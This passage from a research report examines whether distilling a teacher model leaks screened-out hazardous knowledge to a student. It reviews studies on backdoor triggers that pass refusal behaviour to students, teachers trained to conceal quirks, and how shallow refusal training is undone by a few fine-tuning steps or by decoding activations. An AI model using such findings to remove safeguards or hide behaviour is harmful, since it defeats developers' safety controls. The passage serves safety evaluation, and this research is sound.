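The calculation is easiest when both students answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general because they reduce noise at no extra cost. Questions that both students get right, or both get wrong, don't show which one knows more. What matters is the share on which they disagree, $p_{\text{disc}}$. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on testing video models, gives a formula for the smallest detectable difference, which rearranges to

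$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\; p_{\text{disc}}}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose the student scores 25% and its control 20%, and they disagree on 20% of the questions. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 628$$

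If the students answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 1,090. Mansurov and colleagues tested on the GPQA Diamond subset, which has only 198 questions. At the same rate of disagreement, that is enough to reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

The figure of 628 assumes that the questions are independent. TOFU's questions aren't, because a student that has learned about an author may get several of the 20 questions about that author right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. A common approximation multiplies the required number of questions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per author and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9, so the experiment needs about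 1,820 questions on 92 authors. Asking one question about each of 628 authors would take fewer questions.

Averaging several answers to each question also reduces the noise in a model's score. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance.

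None of this accounts for variation between training runs. If scores vary by about two points (one standard deviation) from run to run, detecting a five-point leak would take roughly 1,300 independent questions and at least five pairs of student models. Showing that a screen reduces leakage by five points roughly doubles these requirements, because it involves comparing two differences, each with its own noise.

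A small experiment that finds no significant leakage is therefore weak evidence that a screen works. Even with 628 questions, a measured leakage of zero would be compatible with true leakage of up to about 3.5 points, and variation between runs would raise that limit.

### Do results on isolated facts apply to procedures?

Making a weapon takes a long series of steps, all of which have to work. Li and colleagues say a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological capability may also require interpreting images and using tools.

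Tests of individual facts may exaggerate the danger, because a student needs to know every step of a procedure. If a procedure has 20 steps and a student has an independent 50% chance of knowing each, it will know all of them about one time in a million. At 85% per step the chance is 4%, and at 90% it is 12%. A five-point difference in factual leakage may therefore matter much more at high scores than at low ones.

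The steps in a real procedure depend on one another. A student model that understands chemistry may be able to infer a missing temperature, and a person using the model can look up a missing detail or learn it by trial and error. A good fictional fact is designed so that the student can't infer it, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell leakage from guessing. But much of expertise consists of working out what nobody has written down, so isolated facts represent it poorly. Tests that rely on them could therefore underestimate leakage, particularly from soft labels, which helped reasoning more than factual recall in He and colleagues' experiments.

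An invented craft would be a closer proxy. Researchers could write a small simulator with random rules for making a fictional material, train one teacher on accounts of successful and failed batches, and train the other on a craft with different rules. They could then ask the students to plan a batch or diagnose a fault that appears in none of the accounts, and run the plan in the simulator to see whether it works. The scoring would still be exact and the knowledge unavailable elsewhere, and the test would reward combining steps. It wouldn't test hands-on laboratory skill, or how much the student's ordinary scientific knowledge could add to what leaked.

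## Which mode leaks more when both are tested?

Which mode leaks more depends on what the teacher passes on. In the few experiments that compare them, text distillation passes on somewhat more of the teacher's memorised wording, while soft labels pass on far more behaviour that never appears in the text. Both seem to pass on exam knowledge about equally well. None of these experiments used hazardous knowledge, so their implications for a hazard screen depend on whether such knowledge most resembles memorised wording, behaviour absent from the text, or exam knowledge.

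### Exam answers

Mansurov and colleagues' number-sequence experiment, which showed that clean-looking text can raise a student's exam score, was part of a larger comparison. They fine-tuned teachers on multiple-choice science exams. Each teacher then answered 3,000 everyday questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and continued 3,000 sequences of numbers. For each set of text, one student trained on the text alone, and another trained on the same text with the teacher's probabilities for the top 1,000 tokens as its target at each position. None of the text contained exam questions.

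The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. Each taught two students, one that started from the same base model as the teacher and a smaller one from the same family. The table gives the four students' average gain over their scores before distillation, in percentage points.

| Exam | Text, Dolly | Soft labels, Dolly | Text, numbers | Soft labels, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.81 | 4.81 | 3.17 | 1.90 |
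| ARC-Challenge | 3.16 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 1.92 |

On GPQA, the four students together gave 246 right answers out of 792 in each mode, up from 208 before distillation. But GPQA's 198 questions are too few to establish that the modes are equal. Sampling error alone could change one student's score by 6.2 points in either direction (with 95% confidence) if the student and its original version disagree on 20% of the questions, or by 8.5 points if they disagree as often as two random guessers. The largest gain for any one student was 6.6 points, or 13 questions.

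Pooling the four students narrows the margin to between 3.1 and 4.3 points, or somewhat more because they all answered the same questions. The average gain of 4.81 points is therefore probably real. But the same margin applies to the comparison between modes, so a three-point advantage for either one could go undetected in this experiment.

Some of the gain may also come from distillation in general. Mansurov and colleagues trained control students from a teacher without the exam training, but only for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. With Dolly prompts, the student of the exam-trained teacher beat its control on GPQA by 10 questions in text distillation and by 8 in soft-label distillation. With number sequences, it led by only 3 questions in text distillation and 2 in soft-label distillation.

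ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions and gives clearer results. With Dolly prompts, the student beat its control by 8.0 points with text and 7.7 with soft labels, both well beyond sampling error. With number sequences, it led by 8.9 points with text and 3.5 with soft labels, but most of that gap comes from the controls, whose scores differed by 4.5 points. The two students of the exam-trained teacher scored within a point of each other. Each condition had one training run, so a difference of a few points between modes is weak evidence that one leaks more.

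#### Memorised answers or general ability?

The GPQA teachers had trained on all 198 test questions and could memorise the answers, while the ARC-Challenge teachers had to learn something more general. On GPQA, the Qwen teacher's score rose from 24% to 57% and the Gemma teacher's from 29% to 65%. With Dolly prompts, same-size students recovered 9% to 19% of these gains.

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's teacher gained 6.9 points, and its same-size student recovered 62% of that gain when trained on text and 64% when trained on soft labels. General ability at an exam may therefore pass to a student much more easily than memorised answers do, in either mode. The Gemma results can't confirm this because the teacher didn't improve, scoring 89.4% before its exam training and 88.6% after. That is a simpler explanation for the Gemma students' small gains on ARC-Challenge than the one Mansurov and colleagues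 suggest, which is that the students had little room to improve.

Part of the general ability may be skill with the format. The teachers learned to answer with a single letter in the tests' template, while the control teacher had no such practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that this kind of practice added about two points to their models' scores, so it could explain some of the gain but probably not eight points on ARC-Challenge. A teacher trained on an unrelated multiple-choice exam would be a better control.

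### A refusal that the text didn't show

The same researchers gave other teachers a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a planted trigger. They trained each teacher on about 1,000 instructions, adding the trigger to half of them and pairing those with one fixed refusal sentence. The teachers then refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts and answered nearly all others normally. The students trained on the teachers' normal behaviour, with no examples of the backdoor.

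The most effective trigger scattered three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", through the prompt. After distillation on Dolly questions, the students refused triggered prompts at these rates:

| Student | Text | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The gap is too large to be sampling error. The Gemma-4B student refused only 4% of prompts without the trigger, so it had learned to refuse mainly when the trigger was present. But the 57.5% average is for the most effective trigger. With the other three, a nonsense word ("BadMagic") and two five-digit numbers, soft-label students refused 22% of triggered prompts on average and text students refused 1.4%.

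Mansurov and colleagues borrowed the common-word trigger from earlier work on backdoors that survive distillation. The full combination of words is rare, but the individual words occur in many ordinary questions. Suppose the word "many" alone raises the teacher's probability of opening with an apology from 0.01% to 0.1%. Even if all 3,000 questions contained the word, the teacher would write only about three refusals, too few to teach a student much, but the increase would appear in every soft label for those questions.

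This can't be the whole explanation. Everyday questions hardly ever contain "BadMagic", yet Gemma-4B's soft-label student refused 41.5% of prompts that did. It may have learned to refuse any prompt with something odd in it. One student declined to list countries to visit "19152" on the grounds that the year looked like a typo. A test with a nonsense word the teacher had never seen would show how much of the effect depends on the trigger itself.

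The students also refused in their own words and never wrote the teacher's fixed sentence, so searching their answers for it would have found no sign of the backdoor. Text distillation may also have passed on a trace of the backdoor. On triggered prompts, the Gemma-4B text student gave the tokens of the fixed sentence a typical probability of 25%, compared with 4% before distillation and 56% for the soft-label student. But this measurement had no control student, and training on Dolly answers from any teacher might have had a similar effect.

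Other implanted behaviours fit the same pattern. In preliminary tests for *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that soft labels passed on a teacher's hidden quirks more strongly than text did. Text still passed on some quirks after a grader had removed every visible demonstration of them.

### Memorised passages

Borkar and colleagues compared the modes on exact wording. Their teacher was a 12-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family built for research, which they fine-tuned on a million web passages of 256 tokens each. They then trained three copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model:

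- an ordinary model, on the original passages
- a soft-label student, on the original passages with the teacher's probabilities as targets
- a text student, on passages in which the teacher had written everything after the first 50 tokens

A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, wrote the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages and the ordinary model 0.17%. Distillation in either mode produced a student that had memorised 0.07%, less than half the ordinary model's rate. The two students differed in which passages they could reproduce.

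| Who else had memorised the passage | Passages | Text student | Soft-label student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and ordinary model | 1,372 | 673 | 676 |
| Teacher only | 1,955 | 50 | 18 |

The teacher-only passages are the best measure of what came from the teacher. The text student recited 50 of them (2.6%) and the soft-label student recited 18 (0.9%). Chance in the choice of passages is unlikely to explain this difference, though variation between training runs might explain part of it.

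The numbers also depend on the model family. For Qwen-3, soft-label distillation produced a student that had memorised 0.26% of the passages. Of those, 27% were teacher-only, or about 700 passages, compared with 18 for Pythia. The published comparison between modes uses Pythia, so it isn't clear whether teacher-generated text would still leak more than soft labels with Qwen-3.

#### Forced memorisation

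Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the token that comes next in the passage, however unpredictable that token is. Over four passes through the data, the ordinary model learned to recite some passages that were too complex for it to predict well. It gave a high probability to the right tokens in those passages, but its overall uncertainty remained much higher than the teacher's. Borkar and colleagues call this forced memorisation. A soft-label student that can't match the teacher's certainty can learn a flatter distribution instead, and then it doesn't recite the passage. The soft-label student failed to recite 696 passages that the teacher and the ordinary model had both memorised.

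This account seems incomplete. The teacher was confident about the passages it had memorised, and a confident soft label is nearly the same as a single right answer, so the two losses should have nearly the same effect on the student. The temperature of 2 probably matters. If the teacher gives 90% to the right token and 0.1% to each of 100 others, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the right token's share to 23%. The student then uses much of its limited capacity to match the other tokens. Borkar and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced memorisation.

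Forced memorisation also can't explain why the text student memorised so little, because that student was trained with the ordinary loss. A more likely reason is that it rarely saw the original wording. The teacher could recite only 0.33% of the passages and wrote a different continuation for the rest. When the teacher did recite a passage, the text student got the exact wording, with one target token at every position. That would explain why it memorised more of the teacher-only passages.

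#### Was anything withheld?

These results provide little evidence about withheld knowledge. The soft-label student trained on the same passages as the teacher, and the text student trained on text its teacher generated from the opening words of those passages. A developer with a hazard screen would have removed hazardous passages from the student's data altogether.

Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that the soft-label student had memorised and distilled again from the same teacher, which had trained on all of them. This time the student memorised four passages, which the researchers describe as new. If they also tested the student on the removed passages, it memorised none of them from the teacher's probabilities on the remaining text. This is good evidence that removing a passage stops a student from reciting it, but the student could still have learned the facts it contained.

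#### Two smaller studies

Which mode leaks more can depend on the size of the student. In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Dolly examples and distilled it into three smaller GPT-2 models. The table shows the share of 3,000 training answers that each student reproduced exactly.

| Student's parameters | Ordinary training | Soft labels | Text | Reverse KL |
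|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| About 350 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

The soft-label student scored 16 points higher than the text student at the largest model size and 3 points lower at the smallest. The comparison is uneven because Singh combined the soft-label loss with ordinary training on the original answers, while the text student was trained only on the teacher's text. A large student has more capacity to memorise those original answers, which could explain its high score without any contribution from the soft labels.

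Text distillation doesn't always reduce memorisation either. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025), students trained on a teacher's translations reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than models trained on the originals. They were also 57% more likely to produce a memorised translation after seeing only part of the source sentence. One student produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from a Polish phrase that was missing its words about football.

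The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the originals exactly, compared with 0.33% for the Pythia teacher, because a source sentence largely determines its translation. This may explain why the result looks like the opposite of the Pythia result. Text distillation seems to pass on memorised wording mainly when the teacher writes it out. A hazard screen can be applied to that text, although a filter for dangerous topics would not target harmless memorised details such as a football team.

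### Tracing a teacher's training data through its student

Privacy researchers were already testing what distillation leaks before these studies. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tried to infer from a student which examples its teacher had trained on, which is called a membership inference attack. They trained thousands of small models, mostly on images and tables, with and without particular examples, and measured how each example changed the models' outputs. The teacher and student trained on separate examples, so anything about the teacher's data that could be inferred from the student came from the soft labels.

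The attack worked almost as well on students as on teachers for many examples. In one case, predictions on ten other images were enough to tell, with 73% accuracy, whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability of "bird" that the teacher gave them. Most of the information was in those probabilities. Similarly, the small networks in Behrens and Zdeborová's work learned about a missing class from soft labels for other classes.

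Less certain teacher predictions leaked more. When the student's images came from a different collection with categories the teacher had never learned, the teacher spread its probability more widely and the attack improved. Unrelated training data is therefore not automatically safer in soft-label distillation. But every student in these experiments learned from soft labels, so the experiments don't show whether soft labels leak more than teacher-generated text.

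Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, compared leakage from text and soft-label distillation in language models. They split the Dolly examples into separate halves for teacher and student and tested six distillation methods, including text distillation, soft labels on human-written answers, and several methods that use reverse KL or student-generated text. They used seven attacks to try to identify the teacher's examples, and all six methods leaked some information.

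Soft labels and text were both among the leakiest methods when judged by how well an attack ranked examples overall. Text leaked most on a stricter measure, which counts the examples an attacker can identify with few false alarms. For students from the OPT model family, an attacker who accepted a 1% rate of false alarms identified 67% more of the teacher's examples after text distillation than after the other methods. But averaged over methods and attacks, the attacker identified less than 2% of the examples, compared with 1% for random guessing. When the researchers varied only the loss, forward KL leaked most and reverse KL least.

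Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for text to teachers repeating sentences from their training data. This agrees with the larger number of teacher-only passages in Borkar and colleagues' text student. But the text and soft-label students trained on different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's probabilities.

The study also reports that for 11.35% of the samples, the student had memorised the same number of tokens as the teacher. That figure is hard to interpret without a control student. Recitation was highest for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, the same tasks on which membership attacks worked badly. Answers in these tasks are often short or already in the prompt, so a student could probably give many of them without relying on what the teacher had memorised.

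### Why the results differ

The results are easier to reconcile when sorted by what the teacher had to pass on and whether that appeared in the text. The last row refers to the experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a random neural network.

| What the teacher had | In the text? | Text student | Soft-label student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,955 memorised web passages | Yes | Recited 50 | Recited 18 |
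| Answers to GPQA questions | No | Gained 4.81 points | Gained 4.81 points |
| Refusal after a trigger | No | Refused 1.1% | Refused 57.5% |
| A random network's outputs | No | Explained none of the variance | Explained 38%, with masked soft labels |

Text distillation works best for passing on exact wording that the teacher writes out. The student is trained on each token as the single right answer, so it doesn't have to divide its capacity among alternatives. Soft labels on the same wording add those alternatives, which help the student predict text in general but make it less likely to recite the wording.

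Exam training appears to change the teacher's behaviour broadly. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that it shifts the probabilities slightly at many positions, so even samples about other subjects contain enough evidence of the shift for a student to learn it. The triggered refusal has very little effect on ordinary prompts. Its traces are mostly in probabilities too small to influence 3,000 samples, so soft labels have the advantage there.

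That advantage may shrink with more data, because unscreened text differs from soft labels mainly in being noisier. If the teacher apologised in one answer in a thousand, 3 million answers would contain about 3,000 apologies, perhaps enough to teach a text student the same habit. The low refusal rate after text distillation therefore may not hold for training sets of the size developers use. A screen could remove the apologies from the text, but the teacher's tendency to apologise would remain in the soft labels.

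No row of the table closely matches hazardous knowledge. Like the triggered refusal, it should seldom appear in answers to everyday questions. But the students could already refuse requests before distillation, so they only had to learn when to do it. A student that was never trained on text about a laboratory method would have to learn many specific details, and the 57.5% figure doesn't measure how many would transfer. The GPQA result concerns knowledge, but the students had already been trained on a lot of science, and part of the gain may come from better guessing.

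Soft labels might teach missing facts better than some results suggest. He and colleagues found that soft labels slowed factual learning, but their student already knew 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of and only 5% of those it was least certain of, so the facts left to learn were mostly ones the teacher was unsure of. A student trained on filtered data lacks hazardous facts because a developer removed them, and the teacher may be quite certain of many. In students that started from random weights, soft labels taught the facts the teacher was surest of better than ordinary training did. However, the soft-label and ordinary students trained on the same text, while a student trained on filtered data would see much less text about the subject.

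### No matched test on hazardous knowledge

No published experiment appears to compare text and soft-label distillation on hazardous knowledge, or on a close substitute such as the WMDP questions. Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean and arithmetic addressed a different question. The random-network experiment comes closest to testing a skill that the student could get only from the teacher. Soft labels transferred more in that experiment, but its student began as a copy of the teacher's base model, as did half of the student models in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments.

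I expect soft labels to leak more once a developer screens the text. Text distillation's clearest advantage is passing on wording that the teacher writes out, and a screen can remove that wording if it detects it. But soft labels also convey information about words the teacher didn't write, and screening the text doesn't remove that information. How much more they would leak is unknown, and for long procedures both modes might leak very little.

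## Does a teacher that refuses still pass on what it knows?

Most large models that developers could use as teachers have had refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This protects a student less than it might seem to, because refusal training changes how a model begins its answers much more than what it knows. The student's protection therefore depends heavily on which text the teacher computes probabilities for.

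### A change in the first few tokens

The standard account is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared chat models with their base models, the versions before refusal training, on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already finish a refusal, so training only had to supply the opening. When the researchers ran both kinds of model over prewritten harmful answers, the KL divergence between their predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

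A teacher that refuses mostly keeps its hazardous knowledge. Six training updates on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. So few examples could hardly have taught it the content of all those answers, although the automated judge scored harmfulness, not accuracy. Qi and colleagues also discuss earlier work that found harmful answers in the output probabilities of models that refuse.

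Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates on the opening. The gradient on the correct token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus one. If a base model gives "I" a 2% chance of opening its reply, the gradient is −0.98. If it then gives "cannot" a 95% chance after "I apologize, but I", the gradient is only −0.05. In the two base models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50%. The gradient at that level is still −0.5, so the difference in gradients can be only part of the explanation.

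Qi and colleagues give another reason, which matters more for distillation. Refusal training rarely changes a model's predictions in the middle of a harmful text, because people don't write training examples that start explaining something dangerous and then refuse halfway through.

Some newer methods suppress unsafe tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers, and its method raised average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, so a developer would have to measure how far into an answer a particular teacher's training has an effect.

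A refusing teacher is different from one that can't answer. Suppose three teachers all fail to say what goes into quillane, the invented sealing compound. The first knows the recipe but refuses to give it. The second has been through unlearning, so its outputs no longer express the recipe, though its weights may still hold some of it. The third never saw the recipe and has nothing to pass on. Their replies may look alike, but the refusing teacher should predict the ingredients in a written recipe well, and the other two should predict them badly. Telling the second teacher from the third would take a relearning test.

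### Distillation on harmless text only

The teacher rarely refuses harmless prompts, so refusal training hardly affects its output on them. Its soft labels convey hazardous knowledge only where a harmless prefix happens to lead up to that knowledge, which is also true of a teacher that answers everything.

Hidden states could expose more. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, gave chat models a neutral sentence naming a country, an occupation or a person. They then trained a linear formula to predict, from the activations alone, how the model would answer questions it normally refuses. For Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most questions and sometimes above 0.9. Formulas fitted to a base model often worked on its chat version too, so refusal training had left much of the representation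 unchanged. A student that matched such activations on a harmless sentence would receive the refused information. But the answers were single numbers, such as a country's average IQ, and often reflected prejudice. A laboratory procedure may be harder to decode.

Distillation can also pass on what a teacher hides more readily than the habit of hiding it. Prasanna and colleagues trained teachers to conceal a quirk, then distilled them into students using soft labels on ordinary chat. When asked directly, the teachers revealed the quirk 22% of the time. Students that started from the same base model as the teachers revealed it up to 65% of the time, but students built on a different base model did so at most 18% of the time. Hazardous knowledge might not pass as easily, because a quirk is a disposition and these teachers were lightly modified copies of the shared base model.

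Distillation on harmless text can also weaken the student's own refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using the Dolly instructions. All the teachers and students already had refusal training. The training loss gave equal weight to soft labels and the human-written answers. The table gives each student's rate of harmful answers on the test where distillation did that student the most damage.

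| Student | Test | Before | Ordinary training on the same data | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary training did as much damage as distillation, so the teacher's probabilities were probably not the main cause. Leaving out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's reduced the harm, with rates of 29.8%, 19.2% and 17.8%. *DataShield* (2026) found that the harmless examples most likely to erode safety mainly shift a model's first few tokens. Refusal training also acts mostly on those tokens, so further training can easily undo its effect there.

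A teacher with weak refusals can pass that weakness to its student, even through answers to harmless prompts. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two chat models and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained students from the same model families on those answers, then tested the students on 100 harmful requests. With the most altered teachers, the Qwen student gave unsafe answers to 60% of the requests and the Llama student to 33%, compared with 6% and 2% for control students trained on the unaltered teachers' answers. About a fifth of that Llama teacher's own test answers were garbled, but a student of a more mildly altered Llama teacher, which garbled almost none, still gave unsafe answers to 25% of the requests.

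These rates all measure willingness to answer, not whether a student learned anything dangerous. A student pretrained on filtered data might comply but have little hazardous knowledge to share. The risk is that it stops refusing and also gains that knowledge from another source.

### Hazardous prompts answered by refusals

A developer may include hazardous prompts to teach the student to refuse them. If the teacher replies "I can't help with that", the text contains no hazardous knowledge beyond the prompt.

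Soft labels add a little at the start of the reply. Suppose the prompt asks for quillane's main ingredient and the teacher's first-token probabilities are 98% for "I", 1.9% for "Quillane" and 0.1% for "resin", the true answer. The student gets a faint signal for "resin", and distilling at a temperature of 2 would raise it to 2.7%. After that, every prefix contains the beginning of a refusal, so the rest of the recipe doesn't appear. A one-word fact could leak this way, but a long procedure could hardly do so directly. (This assumes that the developer computes soft labels only on the reply. If the training code also covers the prompt, any hazardous details in it become text for the teacher to score.)

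Training on a teacher's refusals can still make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts, written in ten languages and designed to elicit unsafe answers. They trained three students on the replies and tested them on 3,150 other prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also repeated the training with only the teacher's simple refusals. The table shows the share of test prompts that led to an unsafe answer.

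| Student | Before | All of the teacher's replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

In repeated runs, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was not statistically significant. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

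The last column suggests that the kind of reply matters. A language model classed only 57% of the teacher's replies as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful discussions of sensitive subjects. A student trained on those borderline replies may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher stops. The teacher also gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. If it did so as often on the training prompts, nearly 900 of its "refusals" were unsafe answers, which a hazard screen might have caught. General forgetting is a weaker explanation. After training on simple refusals, Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 70% to 61%, but the model gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as before.

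Other kinds of distillation data also have mixed effects. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after distillation on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. When harmful requests came with added text urging compliance, Llama-3.1-70B's rate of unsafe answers on one test rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B became more resistant to the same kind of added text. These students were trained on reasoning text rather than refusals, so the results show how much the outcome varies between models but don't test refusal data.

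Refusals can also transfer without much harm. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the student wrote text, and a teacher that refused nearly everything scored it. The student became safer but didn't copy the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests.

### Hazardous documents that the teacher scores

The greatest exposure probably comes when a developer has the teacher compute soft labels on existing documents, because the teacher receives no request to refuse and writes no reply. If the screen has missed a recipe for quillane, the teacher predicts each next word of it, and its best predictions are the correct ingredients and quantities.

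Refusal training changes these positions least. Qi and colleagues found that a chat model's predictions deep inside a harmful answer stayed close to the base model's. A bare document also lacks the markers that introduce a chat model's reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harmful content were far clearer at those markers than at the words of the answer. Both results come from conversations, so applying them to documents is an inference, though a reasonable one.

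A refused question gives the student one soft label at the point where an answer could begin. A 1,000-token recipe gives it about 1,000 soft labels, nearly all of them computed after a hazardous prefix. These labels may also correct mistakes in the recipe. The teacher's refusals in conversation have little or no effect on the labels it produces for the recipe.

Developers do consider chat models as teachers. *Ministral 3* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same teacher when distilling into a three-billion-parameter model during pretraining. The instruction-tuned teacher's student did better on science and mathematics tests and about as well on general knowledge. A developer might reasonably choose that teacher for its quality and assume that its refusals also make it safer.

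The exposure is limited to hazardous documents in the student's training set, and a good screen should remove most of them. The student would learn from the remaining documents in ordinary training anyway, so the teacher adds only the extra information in its probabilities. The teacher's own training may also limit the exposure, because a method that suppresses harmful content deep into an answer could also change the teacher's predictions on documents. However, the measurements so far cover only answers to harmful requests.

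No published experiment appears to have tested distillation from a refusing teacher on documents it would refuse to write. Researchers could test this safely with facts about invented people, including their fathers' jobs. They could teach the facts to two copies of a model, train one copy to refuse questions about them, and then train a student on each copy's soft labels for biographies in which every father's job is wrong. The students couldn't learn the correct jobs from the text, so any they learned would have come from the soft labels. If refusal training is as shallow as Qi and colleagues found, both students should learn about the same number of correct jobs.

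## What changes when the teacher grades the student's own text?

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the training text and the teacher only scores it. The teacher therefore has no hazardous documents to predict, and a student pretrained on filtered data seldom generates anything hazardous itself. How much this protects the student depends mainly on the loss. With reverse KL, the usual choice, the student slowly picks up facts and errors that it almost never produces, but readily picks up skills and general tendencies. Forward KL removes most of that protection, even when the student generates all the text.

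### One training step

Two papers from 2023 established the method for language models. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, used reverse KL to discourage students from writing text that the teacher would find very unlikely. Generalised knowledge distillation, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, extended the approach to other divergences. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, describes a simple version that scores only the tokens the student wrote. One step goes like this:

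1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts (by default 64 prompts, with four responses each). The software records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each response in a single pass and computes its own probability for the same tokens, given the same preceding text.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The score is positive if the teacher found the token more likely than the student did.
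4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Each token gets credit only for its own score, not for anything that follows it.

The slightly changed student then writes the next batch. Averaged over many samples, these updates follow the gradient of reverse KL at each position.

The score measures how likely the teacher would be to continue the text the same way, not whether the text is true. In one example from the post, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from what the student had already written.

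### Why reverse KL moves a rare choice slowly

Take a point in the text where the student has two options, a rare one and its usual one. Let $s$ be the student's probability for the rare option and $t$ the teacher's. The student's log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} s = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, equal the difference between the two options' logits. Reverse KL at this point is

$$s\ln\frac{s}{t} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-t}$$

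Its slope with respect to $s$ is $\operatorname{logit} s - \operatorname{logit} t$. But training adjusts logits, not probabilities, and $s$ changes with the log-odds at a rate of only $s(1-s)$. The gradient is the product of the two. An update with learning rate $\eta$ raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, which doubles the movement of the log-odds:

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad 2\eta\, s(1-s)\,(\operatorname{logit} t - \operatorname{logit} s)$$

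For forward KL, the slope with respect to $s$ is $(s-t)/[s(1-s)]$. The factor $s(1-s)$ cancels, leaving

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad 2\eta\,(t - s)$$

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to compare the two losses. The table shows the initial push per visit for a learning rate of 1 and a teacher that takes the rare option 20% of the time. The last row applies the same formulas to a much rarer choice.

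| Student's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Forward push divided by reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.200 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.380 | 6 |
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.399 | 48 |
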